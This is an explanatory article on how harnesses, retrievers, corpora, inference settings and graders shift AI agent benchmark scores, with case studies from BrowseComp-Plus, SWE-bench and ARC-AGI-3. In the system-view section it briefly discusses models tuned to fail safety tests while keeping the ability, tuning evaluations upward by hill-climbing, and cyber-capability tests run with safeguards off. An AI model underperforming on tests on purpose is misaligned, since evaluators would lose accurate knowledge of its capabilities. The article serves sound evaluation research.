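# How information access and retrieval change the measured performance of AI agents, and how to separate environmental from model-level causes

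## What an agent score measures, and what can change it while the model stays the same

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps. It can search, open documents or run code, and it uses the results to choose its next step. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading each attempt. They usually publish the result as one percentage beside the name of a model. The model is only one of several things that produce this percentage, though presenting it this way makes it look like a property of the model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, defines the harness as the software that processes inputs, handles tool calls and returns results, and explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

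When an agent looks things up, its score also depends on which documents are available and how the search engine ranks them. All of these factors can change while the model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same. Dammu (2026), in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, warns that a measured score may therefore fail to separate reasoning from memory, and access to evidence from the use of it.

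### One question through the loop

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, gives the example of a question that asks how many publications a particular author has. The expected answer is 7, and the evidence is the author's own web page, which lists the publications but may not state the total.

The harness starts the run by building a prompt from the question, instructions and a description of the search tool. Two evaluations can differ at this step, since one prompt may instruct the model to search while another only presents search as an option.

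Next the model writes a query. The wording depends on the weights, the prompt, and chance. For example, if the weights hold some information about the author, the model can add the name of a university. Chance matters because models normally pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random.

The retriever then ranks the documents in the corpus, the collection that the agent can search. Two common kinds of retriever are BM25 and embedding retrieval. BM25 scores a document higher the more often it contains the query's words, giving more weight to rare words and lowering the scores of long documents. Its setting k1 controls how soon further repeats of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much length counts. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark on making code run faster, sets k1 to 1.0 and b to 0.3. Embedding retrieval compares the meaning of the query with that of each document.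 A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the retriever returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. A search for "publications" can therefore find a page headed "Selected papers", which BM25 would rank low if the page contains none of the query's words.

Evaluators usually measure a retriever by recall, the share of the relevant documents that a search returns. Recall@5 counts only the first five results. Evaluators also compute recall over an agent's whole run, as the share of the evidence documents that at least one of its searches returned. This second figure depends on both the retriever's ranking and the model's skill at writing queries, so either could cause a low value.

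After ranking, the harness decides how much of the result reaches the model. The standard BrowseComp-Plus setup passes on only the first 512 tokens of each of five documents. If the author's page opens with a long biography, the model may receive the right page without the list it needs to count. For 86.5% of the benchmark's questions, though, the answer appears within the first 512 tokens of at least one document. A second tool that opens whole documents would let the model read the rest of the page.

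The model now searches again or answers. Much of that choice depends on its weights, but the harness may also cap the number of steps, summarise earlier results as the context fills, or retry a malformed tool call.

At the end, a grader compares the agent's answer with the stored answer, 7. In BrowseComp-Plus, the grader is another language model, gpt-4.1. On the live web, the score also depends on when the agent searches. If the author has published an eighth paper since someone wrote the question, an agent that counts correctly gets no credit.

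### Sorting the causes

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as B(M, H), a function of model and harness, and use the notation to divide the variance of scores between the two. An agent that searches needs more arguments:

S = f(M, C, R, H, I, D, G) + ε

Here M is the model's weights, C the corpus, R the retriever, H the harness (including its tools and any documents it supplies), I the inference settings, D the date, G the grader and ε chance. These eight terms fall into four groups.

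| Kind of cause | What it covers | What can differ between two evaluations of the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | What the model knows without looking, how it searches, how it uses evidence | Nothing in the weights; these causes separate one model from another |
| Environmental | Corpus, retriever, tools, supplied documents, harness; the date, where the web is live | A frozen collection or the open web; BM25 or embeddings; excerpts or full pages |
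| Inference settings | Reasoning effort, sampling temperature | Low or high effort; more or less randomness |
| Measurement | Grader, choice of questions, chance | Exact wording or a lenient judge; one run or ten |

Authors define "environment" differently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) counts the model and its scaffold, or harness, as the agent, and uses "environment" for whatever responds to the agent's tool calls. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat the harness as a controller between the model and its surroundings. Here, the environment includes the harness, because the aim is to find out how much of a score is due to the model's weights.

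Where one draws the line between agent and environment affects how one reads a result. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It solved 63.5% of them in a minimal harness that they had written and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a harness with more features. Under their definition these are two agents, while under the wider one they are a single model in two environments. A second model, DeepSWE-preview, scored 31.4% in the minimal harness and 34.4% in R2E-Gym, which its developers had used to train it. Devstral-2 therefore leads by 32 points in the minimal harness and by half a point in R2E-Gym. The lead changes because of an interaction, in which a change in the environment helps some models more than others, so f is not a sum in which each cause adds a fixed number of points.

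### Settings that leave both the weights and the environment alone

Inference settings form a separate group because they change how a model runs without changing the model or its environment. Reasoning effort, which governs how much intermediate text a model produces before it acts, has the larger effect in search tasks. Chen and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on BrowseComp-Plus with the same embedding retriever throughout. It answered 13.37% of the questions correctly at low effort, 29.88% at medium and 34.58% at high, a spread that might well be mistaken for a difference between models. From low to high effort, the average number of searches per question rose from about 2 to about 24, and the share of evidence documents found rose from 17% to 49%. At least part of the gain therefore probably comes from searching for longer, and the gain would be smaller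 in a harness that stopped the agent after five searches.

Temperature sets how much randomness enters the choice of each token. In the minimal harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's score barely changed (63.5% at its recommended setting of 0.2, 63.8% at 0). Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to make results steadier. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it can change the expected score as well as the noise, as it did for DeepSWE-preview. Even at temperature 0, Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs, which they attributed to rounding and batching in the software that serves the models and to variation in the tools' responses.

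### Graders and chance

Changing the grader can move a score as much as changing the harness. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) graded a model's answers to factual questions with an automatic check for matching text, which gave a score of 36.2. They then read 150 of the answers that the check had marked wrong. Twenty were correct but phrased differently, and another twenty were correct but missing from the answer key. Seventeen belonged to questions that nobody could answer without knowing which date or article the questioner had in mind. When they dropped the unanswerable questions and applied these rates to the whole set, the score rose to 57.8. The new score is extrapolated from a small sample, but neither the model's weights nor its answers had changed. A language model used as a judge will accept differently phrased answers,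 though Anthropic notes that such judges vary from run to run and need checking against human graders.

Even when an evaluator holds everything constant, including the grader, scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times over all 500 problems. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the combinations. An improvement of two or three points between single runs may therefore be only run-to-run variation.

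Three measures describe how success varies over repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the probability that all k do. If an agent has made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate of pass@k for that task is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the m, are all failures. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. A report that gives a percentage without naming the measure can thus mislead by a wide margin.

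Evaluators most often have a single run over n questions and a pass rate p. Miller gives the standard error of such a rate, a measure of how far it would typically stray from the true value by luck:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent answers 77% of 116 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23/116), or about 3.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from roughly 69% to 85%. Many disputed score differences would fit within that interval.

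The formula assumes that the questions are independent draws from a larger pool of similar ones. When several questions are based on the same passage, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, so the formula understates the uncertainty. On DROP, a test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 after accounting for this, compared with 0.44 from the formula alone. The same would apply to a search benchmark with several questions based on one document.

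The formula also includes random variation from both the choice of questions and the run itself. For DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% on 500 problems, it gives 2.1 points, whereas the ten runs on those same problems had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Neither figure accounts for a biased grader or a different retriever, so a narrow interval can still be centered on the wrong value.

### Earlier attempts to separate the parts

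Question-answering researchers faced this problem before today's agents existed. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) built DrQA, which combined a retriever that picked five Wikipedia articles by matching words with a reader, a neural network that marked the answer in them. For 77.8% of the questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the text of the answer appeared somewhere in the five articles. *Open-Domain Question Answering with Pre-Constructed Question Spaces* (2020) reports that DrQA scored 69.5% on SQuAD when it was given the right paragraph and 27.1% when it had to search, and attributes the drop largely to the retriever. That is doubtful, because the system would have scored about 54% if the reader had kept its 69.5% accuracy on the questions where the answer was present. The remaining 27 points must have been lost after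 retrieval, perhaps because the reader had to process five whole articles instead of one paragraph, or because some articles contained the right words without supporting the answer.

Roberts and colleagues likened a system that can search to a student in an open-book exam, and tested their own models closed-book, without access to documents. The largest, with about 11 billion parameters, scored about 35% on Natural Questions, a set of real web queries, against 41.5% for the best system with retrieval in their comparison. On another set, WebQuestions, the closed-book model scored slightly higher (42.8% against 42.4%). A high open-book score is therefore weak evidence that a system made good use of its documents. *NanoKnow* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison by testing the same small models with and without a passage containing the answer. All of them did better with the passage, and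 the relative gain was smaller on average for larger models.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported how the same model performed on software tasks under two kinds of retrieval. The researchers gave models the text of a reported problem and files from the code base, and asked for a correction. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of 2,294 problems when BM25 chose the files. It solved 4.8% when the researchers supplied the files that the human fix had changed, which they called "oracle" retrieval, and 5.93% when they also hid most of the code that the fix had left untouched. Raising the limit on supplied text from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased BM25's average recall of the oracle files from about 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's success rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. The researchers concluded that the models could not pick out the relevant code among so much else.

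Their results also show an early interaction between model and retrieval setting. SWE-Llama 13b, which they had trained on oracle files, solved 91 problems in the oracle setting against Claude 2's 110, but with BM25 it solved only 0.70%, about a third of Claude 2's rate. These scores are now out of date. The models had one attempt at a patch and could not search again, and recent scores on SWE-bench Verified, a later version of the test, are above 80%, according to Anthropic's guide. *SWE-Opt* still uses the same design, running models with oracle files and with BM25.

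## Three views of what an agent score should describe

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The weights and the games were the same in both runs. Neither harness offered documents or a search tool, but they gave the model different access to its own earlier work.

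### One model in two harnesses

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so before every move the harness has to send a new prompt with any information the model should have about the game so far. Models like Astra also write private reasoning before they act, and a harness can send this reasoning back with the next request or drop it. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, drops it but lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, it preserves the reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long.

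Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had objected to the generic harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examines why GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, failed at these games. After each action the harness discarded the model's reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

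ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses, on games that it does not publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The scores compare the model's use of actions with that of human players, so 62.7% is not the share of games it solved. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the one that scored 62.7% ($18,817 against $26,098). Under its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little, but chance is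 unlikely to explain gaps of 36 to 81 points.

The two organisations drew different conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and adds in a footnote that the harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance and does not target the test. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize decided to label and publish both kinds of result from then on because it thinks the harnesses measure different things.

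These questions go back to a disagreement about what a score should describe. Some evaluators want it to describe the model (the model view). Others want it to describe the whole system that people use or could build (the system view). A third group thinks no single score can do either, and that evaluators should estimate how much each component contributes (the component view). The same evaluator may take different views in different evaluations. OpenAI defends the system view on ARC-AGI-3, but when it compared how often models from different developers cause harm while operating a computer, it ran them all in one generic harness "for a fair comparison".

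### The model view

Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus because earlier tests of research agents relied on commercial search engines, which change constantly and whose operators disclose little about how pages are ranked. If two agents use different engines, or the same engine in different months, nobody can tell whether the better score came from the model. Chen and colleagues grant that such a test may compare complete systems at a given time, but object that it does not allow "well-controlled experiments" on the underlying models. BrowseComp-Plus allows these experiments by using a fixed corpus and a fixed retriever. Human annotators also marked which documents contain the evidence for each question, so a researcher can check whether an agent that failed ever received that evidence.

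Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found the same lack of control across the field. Only two of the nine agent benchmarks they chose had earlier results from the same harness for four or more of the models on their list. So they ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on shared infrastructure, at a cost of about $40,000. They also found that some providers replace the weights behind a model's name without notice, so even the model isn't always constant.

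A common harness also protects against overfitting to the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, from December 2025, warns that customising the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing on the evaluation", in which developers adjust the software until the score rises without making the system better at anything else. In ARC Prize's work with Duke University, The Decoder reports, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a harness by hand and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize argues that a score should not credit the model with the intelligence of whoever wrote the harness. It tries to use the same procedure for every test-taker, human or machine, so that none has extra "information, context, strategy, or answers".

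On this view, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is 62.7%, which should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the same harness. Many readers saw a different comparison, because OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had repeated these two scores without saying that the harnesses differed. The gain within the same harness is 55 points, which is still very large, but comparing across harnesses adds another 37 points that nobody can credit to the new weights.

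Critics of the model view reply that no harness is neutral. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in the conversation, and its products keep that reasoning there. A harness that discards it tests the model under conditions that occur neither in training nor in OpenAI's products. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models, but it gives an example that supports the critics. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own programming interface and the generic one that many evaluators use.

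Models don't always lose the same amount in a generic harness, so the choice of harness can change their ranking. Kapoor and colleagues found that on a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. An evaluator who picks either as the standard therefore favours one developer. Chen and colleagues gave every other model the same prompt, but for a similar reason they let Search-R1 keep the prompt its developers had trained it to search with.

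ARC Prize answers that its Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. It considers that decision part of the ability under test, and believes a future general intelligence should manage under these conditions. The jump from Sol to Astra in that harness shows that models can get better at it. The answer is less convincing as a defence of equal treatment for humans and machines, because a person playing the game remembers the reasoning behind the last move without choosing to write it down. It is therefore unclear which of the two harnesses is closer to the conditions under which people play.

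François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, has proposed a compromise. According to Noqta, a company blog, he would ban harnesses built to solve the benchmark but allow general settings available to every customer of a model's API, provided that the tester reports them. This rule would allow the Provider Adapter, but results would still not be comparable across developers, because each developer offers different settings.

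### The system view

Safety evaluators typically want to know how much a model could do in the hands of someone who tries hard. They therefore practise elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance with better prompts, more tools, more time or further training. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gives several reasons for this. People who steal a model, download it or work at the company that made it can retrain it to be more capable. Even if the weights are secure, users of a popular model will try many approaches, and it is hard to predict how much clever prompting and tooling will improve its performance. An outside evaluator may also suspect that a developer has adjusted the model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of the relevant ability, and elicitation makes this kind of cheating harder.

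OpenAI's tests of Astra's ability to attack software followed this reasoning. OpenAI switched off its product safeguards, and on one test, ExploitGym, it removed the six-hour time limit to assess the model's full capability, though it noted that the limit would have made little difference. Limits mattered more on another test, in which models had to exploit recently discovered flaws in the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on that test with a maximum of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

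The Holistic Agent Leaderboard provides a larger example. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists that model at 33.33% in a general-purpose harness and 42.22% in CORE-Agent, a harness that researchers designed for this benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the leaderboard's page *Claude Code* lists his result as 77.78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* says that the leaderboard's team spent three days checking the result before accepting it. *CORE-Bench Hard* notes that Claude Code's advantage was especially large after the team corrected a few grading errors by hand. An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would have reported little more than half the score that the same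 model could reach.

In the notation of the previous section, with everything except the model M and the harness H held constant, a safety evaluator wants to know

C(M) = max f(M, H), taken over every harness that someone might build.

An evaluation tests only a few harnesses. Apart from errors of chance and grading, the best score among them can be lower than C(M) but never higher. Elicitation therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but deciding whether the model is safe to release requires an upper bound. This is the most serious difficulty for the safety version of the system view. Evaluators used to get around it with tasks so hard that models failed them despite every effort. It was then reasonable to infer that the models couldn't do anything harder. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that such tasks had become scarce by early 2026.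 It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 12 hours. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in METR's collection.

METR acknowledges that it is hard to set an upper bound on a model's capability, and treats this as a reason to try to elicit the model's best performance. An evaluator who doesn't try gets a lower score that is no more certain. Astra's 99.9% is the more informative of its two scores for estimating that upper bound, because a person who wants to misuse the model can turn on two documented settings.

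People who build tests on the live web also hold the system view, but because they want to know what a user would get. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 77 tasks, such as finding a bag under $75 that is suitable for a full day of backpacking. Many bags would do, and prices change, so a fixed answer key would reject good recommendations. The benchmark instead grades each result against criteria written in advance, with an average of 7.6 per task. Agents choose their own sources and methods and run in their own command-line programs. Where a task depends on facts from the web, the grader opens the pages that the agent cited and checks whether they support its claims.

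An agent's performance in ordinary use can be far below its maximum capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench when OpenAI ran it without safeguards. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, which the released version refuses to write even as a proof of concept. A customer deciding whether to buy the product and an official worried about stolen weights both need a score for "the whole system", but only the customer needs that system to include the safeguards.

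The usual objection to this view is that if every developer brings its own harness, a leaderboard measures engineering budgets, as Noqta puts it. Huang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by naming both the agent and the model in their results, so readers know the score belongs to the pair. OpenAI gives a stronger reply, recommending retained reasoning and compaction for comparisons between models too, because they best match real-world use in its products. TNW accepts that any developer can use these features but points out that OpenAI sells a model, while an assembled system earned the 99.9%.

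OpenAI's reply would be more convincing if its launch table had followed the advice. In July, the company showed that the same two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, but in September it listed Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Under the system view, testers can use different harnesses for two models if each model is at its best, but they have no reason to compare one model at its best with another in a harness they already know lowers its score.

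### The component view

Zhang and colleagues argue that readers use a single agent score in three incompatible ways: as a property of the model when comparing papers, as a sign of the field's progress when following a benchmark over time, and as a property of the agent when deciding what to deploy. They consider only the last reading well defined, because the score came from a model and a harness together. They accept comparing models with a fixed harness, but the resulting ranking holds only for that harness.

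Their alternative is a factorial design, in which the evaluator runs every model in every harness. The variance of the scores in such a grid splits exactly into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + Var(interaction)

B is the benchmark score. The first term measures how much the models' average scores differ, with each model's scores averaged over all the harnesses. The second measures how much the harnesses' average scores differ, with each harness's scores averaged over all the models. The third is the interaction, which is the variation left over, as when a harness that makes the model check its work helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one. Zhang and colleagues claim that for long tasks and leading models of similar ability, the second and third terms add up to more than the first.

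Some of their support comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. This is suggestive, but the comparison covers only two harnesses, one of which Anthropic developed for its own models. The six models were also at the top of the table, where scores tend to be close, so a wider selection of models would have a larger range. The difference between harnesses would be smaller if the two were more similar.

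If we apply the calculation to the ARC-AGI-3 results, with reasoning effort in place of the model, the harness accounts for about 85% of the variance among Astra's twelve scores, effort for 8%, and their interaction for 7%. Most of the interaction arises because effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. This difference may be weak evidence of how effort works, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. The interaction term also includes chance, since each combination of harness and effort was run only once.

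Most readers want to know how much of the progress from Sol to Astra is due to the model, but the grid lacks a score needed to answer that. It has scores for Astra in both harnesses and for Sol in the Standard harness. The published figure for Sol with the two settings is OpenAI's 38.3%, which comes from the public games, and ARC Prize considers those harder than the unpublished ones. If Sol would have scored 45% on the unpublished games with those settings, the two models would be 55 points apart in either harness, with no sign of an interaction. If it would have scored 90%, the gap would shrink to 10 points in the Provider Adapter. Someone who holds the component view would report neither 62.7% nor 99.9% as Astra's score until someone had measured Sol's missing score.

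One objection to this view is that the harness may matter less as models improve, because they may learn to manage their own notes and recover from their own errors. Astra scored 62.7% in a harness where Sol scored 7.8%, which is some evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues answer that Anthropic redesigned the components of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than removing them. The Astra results also fit their answer, since Astra still gained 36 points or more from a better harness at every level of effort.

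Cost is a more practical obstacle. The twelve runs of Astra cost about $358,000, for one model and two harnesses with no repetitions. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Zhang and colleagues do not require every evaluator to run a full grid. An evaluator may use one fixed harness if the report names it, so that readers do not mistake the result for a fact about the model in general.

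More fundamentally, the shares of variance depend on which models and harnesses are in the grid. Adding one very weak model raises the model's share, and adding one broken harness raises the harness's share. The 85% above describes only the two harnesses that ARC Prize chose, and no one has a list of all harnesses from which to draw a fair sample.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about purpose, and an evaluator can settle that part by stating what a score is meant to describe. The rest depends less on arguments about fairness than on how much a change of harness, retriever or corpus moves scores, and whether it moves every model's score equally. For example, GPT-5 gained 14 points on BrowseComp-Plus from a better retriever, but that figure alone doesn't show whether other models would have gained as much.

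For agents that search, it also matters whether they find answers or confirm what they already know. A user may be equally happy with either, but a researcher comparing search ability needs to tell them apart, because answers from memory can make the retriever look unimportant.

The views also differ on how to score an agent that finds published answers. An agent that finds a worked solution online has arguably done what its user wanted, and under the system view it may deserve credit. If the page is a copy of the test's answer key, the score no longer measures any ability that would carry over to a new question. Evaluators have to decide whether material between these cases, such as a forum discussion of the same problem, counts as leakage.

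A changing web creates a conflict between repeatability and realism. Chen and colleagues froze their documents so that later results could be compared with earlier ones. Huang and colleagues used the live web, arguing that recommendations based on outdated pages are less useful to the people who act on them. A higher score on a live test next year could come from a better model or from pages that have appeared in the meantime.

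The component view depends most heavily on whether the effects can be separated at all, which becomes harder the larger the interactions are.

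## How much the retriever and the corpus change a fixed model's score

The most direct way to measure an environmental effect is to keep the model fixed and change only what its searches return. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus for such experiments. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 15% of the questions correctly with one retriever, 35% with another and 93% when it was given the evidence without having to search. Later experiments confirm that retrieval can move a score by tens of points, but their results conflict on which kind of retriever is better.

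### Building a corpus with known evidence

The questions come from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One asks for the title of a paper on cultural traditions, science and cooking, given only that it appeared before June 2023 and had three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom held a PhD. BrowseComp includes the answers but not the pages that support them, so Chen and colleagues gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI model with web search, and asked it to list the clues in the question and a page supporting each one.

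Chen and colleagues dropped 124 questions because o3 returned no usable evidence, and another 137 because they couldn't download every page o3 had cited. Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours on the remaining 1,005. They marked the text that supported each clue and judged whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents. If the evidence fell short, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. About two thirds of the original questions passed, leaving 830. The average question has 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 are "gold" documents that contain the answer.

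The corpus also needed hard negatives, pages that look relevant but don't support the answer. To find them, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler queries, then collected up to 100 Google results for each query. After they removed duplicates, the corpus had 100,195 documents averaging about 5,200 words.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this method. Because o3 proposed the first set of pages, the evidence may over-represent pages that o3 finds easily. The annotators also could not read every document for every question, so some unmarked documents may support an answer, and the recall figures exclude these even when an agent finds them.

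### The same model with different retrievers

In the main experiment, which used the standard 512-token excerpts, Chen and colleagues compared BM25 with several embedding retrievers. The best of the embedding retrievers was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is built on the open Qwen3 language models. They later added runs with no search.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain over BM25, in points |
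|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.18% | 55.90% | 70.12% | 14.2 |
| o3 | 19.52% | 49.28% | 63.49% | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.13% | 28.67% | 42.89% | 14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.69% | 14.34% | 36.75% | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.42% | 15.54% | 36.14% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.86% | 14.58% | 35.42% | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.13% | 15.54% | 33.01% | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.47% | 19.04% | 28.67% | 9.6 |
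| Qwen3-32B | 0.96% | 3.49% | 10.36% | 6.9 |
| Search-R1-32B | 0.48% | 3.86% | 10.36% | 6.5 |

With 830 questions, the standard error of a score is at most 1.7 points, so chance can't explain even the smallest of these gains. More searching doesn't explain them either. With the better retriever, GPT-4.1 went from 10.4 searches per question to 8.7, and GPT-5 went from 23.2 to 21.7.

The two retrievers differ even more when tested without an agent. When Chen and colleagues used the full text of each question as a single query, recall@5 was 1.2% for BM25 and 14.5% for the embedding retriever. GPT-5, however, eventually found 61.7% of the evidence documents with BM25 and 79.0% with embeddings. The model made up for much of BM25's disadvantage by rewriting its queries more than 20 times. A retriever's single-query recall is therefore a poor guide to how much it will change an agent's score.

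Letting the model read more of each document also helped. With the embedding retriever, adding a tool that opens whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.42% to 43.61%, although the model opened fewer than two documents per question. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, rarely used the tool and gained just over one percentage point.

GPT-5 scored 59.9% when it searched the live web through Google, ten points below its score with an embedding retriever on the fixed corpus. Both the retriever and the documents changed, so the gap does not show that the embedding retriever is better than Google. Every page in the fixed corpus came from a search related to a BrowseComp question, while the web has billions of unrelated pages.

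### Splitting accuracy by what the agent found

Better retrieval can raise a score in two ways. The agent may find the evidence for more questions, or it may do better on questions where it has the evidence, for example because the documents arrive earlier. A basic rule of probability separates the two:

P(correct) = P(retrieved) × P(correct | retrieved) + P(not retrieved) × P(correct | not retrieved)

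P(retrieved) is the share of questions for which the agent's searches returned the evidence, and P(correct | retrieved) is its accuracy on those questions. The last factor is accuracy without the evidence, where correct answers can come from memory, lucky guesses or relevant documents that the annotators failed to mark.

Let a be the accuracy with the evidence and b the accuracy without it. If a new retriever leaves both unchanged, then

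change in P(correct) = change in P(retrieved) × (a − b)

Suppose a is 0.85 and b is 0.12. An agent that finds the evidence for 60% of questions would score 56%, and one that finds it for 80% would score 70%, almost exactly GPT-5's two scores in the table. But the scores fit equally well if a is 0.90, b is 0.26 (GPT-5's accuracy without search) and the retriever raises P(retrieved) from 47% to 69%. The totals alone can't be used to tell which is right, so an evaluator has to record whether the agent retrieved the evidence for each question.

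The recall figures that Chen and colleagues published average over documents, so they can't substitute for P(retrieved). An agent that always finds one of two necessary documents has a recall of 50% but never has the complete evidence. With the better retriever, GPT-4.1's recall rose by 20.5 points and its accuracy by 20.8. If recall were P(retrieved) and a and b stayed the same, a − b would have to be about 1, meaning that GPT-4.1 is always right with the evidence and always wrong without it. That is implausible, because GPT-4.1 makes mistakes even when it receives all the evidence directly.

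A document counts as retrieved even if truncation to 512 tokens cut the relevant passage before the text reached the model. An evaluator could instead count a question as "retrieved" only if the supporting text reached the model. This would lower P(retrieved) and raise a without changing the total.

Even with complete records, an evaluator can't tell from *a* how well the agent would answer the remaining questions if it found the evidence for them. Questions whose evidence is easy to find may also be easier to answer. If so, *a* is too high for the remaining questions, and the formula would overestimate the gain from a better retriever.

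### What the oracle condition estimates

In the oracle condition, the model receives all the marked evidence for a question and doesn't search. With this evidence, GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.25%. The evidence for 50 questions was too long for Qwen3-32B to process, and Qwen3-32B scored about 89% on the other 780.

These runs show that the corpus contains the evidence needed to answer the questions. For every question that GPT-4.1 missed, annotators confirmed that the documents supported the expected answer. The runs also show that both models can usually combine the evidence once they have it, so difficulty reading the documents is not the main reason for their low scores with search.

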